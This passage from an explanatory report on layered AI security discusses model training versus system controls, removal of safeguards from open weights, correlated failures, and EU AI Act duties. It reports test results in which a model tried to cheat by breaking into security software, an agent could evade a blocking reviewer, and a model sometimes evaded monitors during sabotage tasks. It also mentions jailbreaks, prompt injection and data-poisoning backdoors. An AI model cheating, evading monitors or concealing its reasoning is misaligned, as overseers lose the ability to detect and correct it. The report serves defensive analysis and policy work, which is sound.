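OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in tests in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do things like make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take more access than it should. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI calls training a model to behave as intended its "primary lever" against such actions, with monitoring as an additional layer.

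One improved model can also protect many deployers who configure their systems badly. In one test in *Path to Astra*, an automatic reviewer had just blocked an agent's action, and the agent could exploit a poor configuration to get around the reviewer, but Astra never tried. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security software. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did, with the usual safeguards off in both cases.

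A company with a faulty configuration would therefore be safer with Astra, even if it never found the fault. Few owners of exposed Ollama servers ever updated them, whereas a developer that runs its model as a service can replace it for every customer at once. However, OpenAI wrote these tests and had trained Astra particularly to respect restrictions, so the model may do worse in situations nobody anticipated. A jailbreak that works against one customer's assistant may also work against everyone else's, because they all use the same model.

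### When anyone can change the weights

A developer gives up most of these advantages by publishing a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model without its filters and train its refusals away. The developer can't ban these users, monitor what they do or recall their copies. Anthropic caught one China-based user developing software to target air defences. The user was also running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the user's accounts, but not control the other model.

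An owner who wants to remove a model's safety training can do so quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred further training steps or fewer can consistently undo existing methods for making models hard to alter. One explanation is that these methods mostly leave the dangerous knowledge in place and teach the model not to use it. The researchers therefore tried to keep the model from learning it in the first place.

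The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A simple program first picked out documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these documents, about 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version sent some of them to a classifier, which kept those that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

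The researchers tested the filtered models with biology questions that stand in for real weapons knowledge. On one form of the test, the models did no better than chance, and filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects. When the team then tried to teach them the missing science, the filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added by later training had withstood. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid a rival defence, Circuit Breakers. Even honest deployers may therefore remove a safeguard by accident when they tune a model for their own work.

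Ten thousand steps is still not much for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and running it longer would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. An earlier team spent more than $200,000 on the test questions and the related collection of documents, which are fairly harmless, and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect.

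Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, made them worse at using the abstract. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The models were small, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to help build a weapon. Filtering seems less suited to general tendencies, such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on a few precise facts.

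Filtering is a control on data meant to make the model safer, so it belongs partly to each side of the dispute. It could also make access control more useful, because ordinary permissions can restrict access to a database but not to a fact inside the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer that keeps its weights private could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and store it in a database that only trusted users can reach.

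### How the layers multiply

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts to steal files through inbox assistants. If the model accepts 1% of the malicious instructions and the system allows 5% of the resulting actions, there are 5 incidents, by the same calculation as in the earlier example of 1,000 malicious emails.

The table changes one layer at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Model accepts | System then allows | Incidents |
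|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 50% | 5% | 250 |
| 1% | 100% (no system control) | 100 |
| 50% | 100% (no system control) | 5,000 |

In this calculation, a weak model does more damage than a missing system control, but other numbers could reverse the order. When an authorised user asks for harmful text, permission checks block nothing, so the calculation looks like the third row. Only a better model or account monitoring can improve the result. Malware in a package is the opposite case, because the model has no opportunity to refuse it.

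The result of five incidents is also correct only if the system control works as well against attempts that got past the model as against others. A company can't check this by testing the two layers separately. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 attempts come from skilled attackers, who are better at getting past both layers.

| Attempts | Number | Accepted by the model | Would pass the system control | Incidents |
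|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 9,800 | 20 | 400 | about 1 |
| Skilled | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) | about 41 |

Each layer fails as often overall as before, but there are about eight times as many incidents because the failures are correlated. In the worst case, every attempt that gets past the model also gets past the system control, so there are 100 incidents, as many as there would be without that control.

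Layers can also fail together because they share a weakness. A filter that examines one request at a time may miss the same harmless-looking tasks that fooled Claude in the spying campaign. Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what the monitor needs to see. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to hide what it was doing. Still, if a model misbehaved and concealed it, both its training and the monitor would have failed.

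A mail gateway that checks only addresses doesn't have that weakness, though its list may be out of date. To measure how much protection the gateway adds, the company should test it on the attempts that have already succeeded against the model.

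## Who can act on which layer, and what do official rules ask?

A company needs a supply of attacks that have already fooled the model before it can test its mail gateway on them. The model's developer is more likely to have these attacks but can't see the gateway. Few organisations control both layers, so the most useful next step for each depends on which layer it controls.

| Who | Can change in the model layer | Can change in the system layer | Usually can't see |
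|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, safety training, filters | Its own servers, customer accounts, default settings | Each customer's files and permissions |
| Maker of a finished assistant | Choice of model, extra filters | Tools, packages, default permissions | Training records, customers' later settings |
| Company renting a model | Choice of model, extra filters | Files, permissions, suppliers, logs | Training records, weights |
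| Company running open weights | The weights themselves, filters | Everything, including hosting | Training records |

A company that runs an open-weight model has the most control in theory, but it can't tell from the weights which documents the model was trained on, and no developer will replace a faulty model for it overnight. A company that rents a model can't retrain it, but its choice of model still matters a great deal. In Gray Swan's December tests, injections succeeded about 40 times as often against the worst model as against the best.

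### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), a paper by three safety engineers at the University of York, names the two kinds of work. In *upstream* safety, developers assess the general model regardless of its later use, for example by asking whether it could help someone make a bioweapon. *Downstream* safety is the older practice of assessing a system where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on its force because it may touch frail people. If the same robot works in a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

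Engineers sometimes try to assess a component without knowing its final use. One of the three advised on an electric motor for cars and found this hard because the analysis had to cover every possible arrangement, such as one motor on the rear axle or one at each wheel. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Downstream engineers start from a *hazard*, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong rate. They then work back to the faults that could cause it, so they need to know how each component tends to fail. One established method uses guide words to prompt them. For the inbox assistant, the guide words might produce a list like this:

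| Guide word | Possible hazard | What the company would want to know from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The assistant doesn't mention that a supplier's bank details have changed | How often the model overlooks a detail in a long exchange |
| Commission | It sends an email nobody asked for | How often the model obeys instructions in documents |
| Too much | It attaches a whole folder of contracts | How often the model does more than its user requested |
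| Other than | It sends the right file to the wrong person | How often the model confuses similar names |

No one can answer these questions from a single safety score. McDermid and colleagues want developers to turn their test and red-teaming results into descriptions of failure that downstream engineers can use, but they say that how to do this is still a research problem.

Developers also know whether two models were trained on the same data. Models that share training data may also share blind spots, so a company that uses one to check the other may get less protection than it expects. Engineers call it a *common cause failure* when both models fail for the same reason.

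Information should also travel the other way, which the York engineers discuss mainly in terms of regulators. A shipping authority would assess an AI system that plans voyages, drawing on what a national AI regulator knows about the underlying model. If the authority found a fault that could affect other industries, it would report the fault to the national regulator. The national regulator could then consider risks that no single industry's regulator covers, such as booking systems for every form of transport failing at once.

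Security makes this exchange harder. Downstream engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, but such targets usually apply to random faults. An attacker looks for conditions that make a system fail, so a developer who reports a failure rate also needs to describe the attacker.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties at both layers. Most of them fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A firm that sells an assistant built on a rented model is therefore the provider of the system but not of the model. In the Act, a *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system.

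The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Test and protect the most capable general-purpose models | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
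| Prevent sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | Provider of any system that could foreseeably produce them | 2 December 2026 |
| Secure high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | Provider of the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Secure high-risk systems in products such as medical devices | Provider of the system | 2 August 2028 |

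A high-risk system on the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The rule in the first row makes red-teaming a legal duty for some developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it by attacking it, document the results, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The duty to protect the model is meant to prevent things like the theft of its weights, and doesn't make a customer's inbox safe from injected instructions.

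A separate rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers the security of the whole system. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model err. These threats affect both layers, and a provider can't meet the duty just by showing that its model is well trained.

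Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, see a practical difficulty in that the law applies to whole systems, while most robustness research tests models. A low attack success rate for a model is therefore only part of what its provider needs to show. They also think jailbreaks fit best under the cybersecurity rule. That is plausible, but the rule refers to unauthorised third parties, and an employee who jailbreaks his own company's assistant is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

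The rule requires an "appropriate" level of security and leaves the details to technical standards. The draft European standard prEN 18282 covers the same attacks as Article 15. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted one, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to comply. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission had requested standards for the Act by 30 April 2025.

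A provider can also rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. If a high-risk system meets that law's requirements, the AI Act treats it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A recital, an explanatory passage that comes before the articles, limits this to what the product's declaration of conformity covers. If the declaration covered only ordinary software flaws, the provider would presumably still have to address data poisoning.

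The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists lighter duties for deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

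Deployers must also make sure that any input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative". That wording applies more clearly to a biased sample of job applications than to a CV with a hidden instruction, which may still be relevant. Article 26 doesn't mention least privilege, so it requires deployers to restrict permissions mainly when the provider's instructions call for it.

None of these high-risk rules cover an ordinary inbox assistant, but they would probably apply if the company began using it to rank job applicants. Most of the attacks researchers have demonstrated on office assistants and programming agents involve products that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk, though other laws, such as data protection law, still apply to those products.

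The rule on sexual images has a wider reach. It bans a system that could foreseeably produce such images without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. A recital, which isn't strictly binding, lists refusal training and data cleaning among the possible safeguards, along with filters, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse. Including refusal training makes sense here because the harm lies in the output itself.

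### What the official advice adds

Nobody can be fined simply for ignoring guidance, but much of it is more specific than the law. NIST's taxonomy recommends designing applications as if the model were untrusted. The Australian Signals Directorate's supply-chain guidance helps organisations decide which data, models and software to accept. Both apply whether or not a system is "high-risk", so the company can use them for its inbox assistant.

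The British advice on prompt injection, which favours fixed limits on a system's actions, follows a baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI. David C also recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool call. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs but doesn't specify their contents. A company that kept six months of logs showing only sign-in times would learn little from them about a stolen contract.

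OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications helps a team decide what to look for, though Lambros and Wilson found that its ranking matched recorded flaws only weakly. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems, recommends giving each tool only the access it needs, enforcing strict authorisation and recording what agents do.

A contract can make advice binding. For instance, a customer might require its supplier to follow the ETSI standard, and could then claim damages if the supplier didn't.

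### Duties without the information to meet them

A firm that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model must guard against poisoned training data it has never seen. The AI Act addresses this partly by requiring disclosure. According to the European Commission, the model's provider must tell firms building on the model what type of data it used, where the data came from and how it selected them. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has published a template for this summary, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

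This information can show whether a developer was careful, but it reveals little about individual documents. An accurate summary of the training text could easily omit the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor.

The disclosure also goes only to firms that build the model into a system, so a company that buys the finished assistant has no right to it under this rule. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply it unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary.

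There is another gap when a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general assistant to assess applicants. The company then becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the original provider must give the company technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is close to what the York engineers want developers to pass downstream. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a cautious supplier could do in its standard terms.

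The regulation also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or service. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Once the high-risk duties apply, authorities will be able to fine either side for breaking this rule.

Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, understandably, because a volunteer who publishes a small package can't negotiate with every user. But the exemption probably covers packages like LiteLLM's, which attackers compromised twice in 2026, so the firm has to rely on its own precautions for these, such as pinning versions and keeping an inventory. General-purpose models aren't exempt, even when they are open, but it isn't obvious how a firm that downloads one from a public website would get the model's developer to sign anything.

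Changes to a model can also fall outside the rules for model providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A business that tunes a model on its own emails therefore avoids a great deal of paperwork. But the threshold is a poor guide to whether a modified model is still safe, because removing safeguards takes far less compute. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on weapons knowledge, even the longest retraining that the filtered models withstood used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, and older safeguards failed much sooner.

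The high-risk rules give the company with the ordinary inbox assistant no rights to information, so it has to negotiate for them. It could ask its supplier for the same information about failure modes, the same test access, and notice before the model changes so that it can rerun its own tests. A small customer of a large developer may have to accept standard terms. A supplier's promise of a clean model might help the company recover its losses, but the company would still need to limit what the assistant can send.
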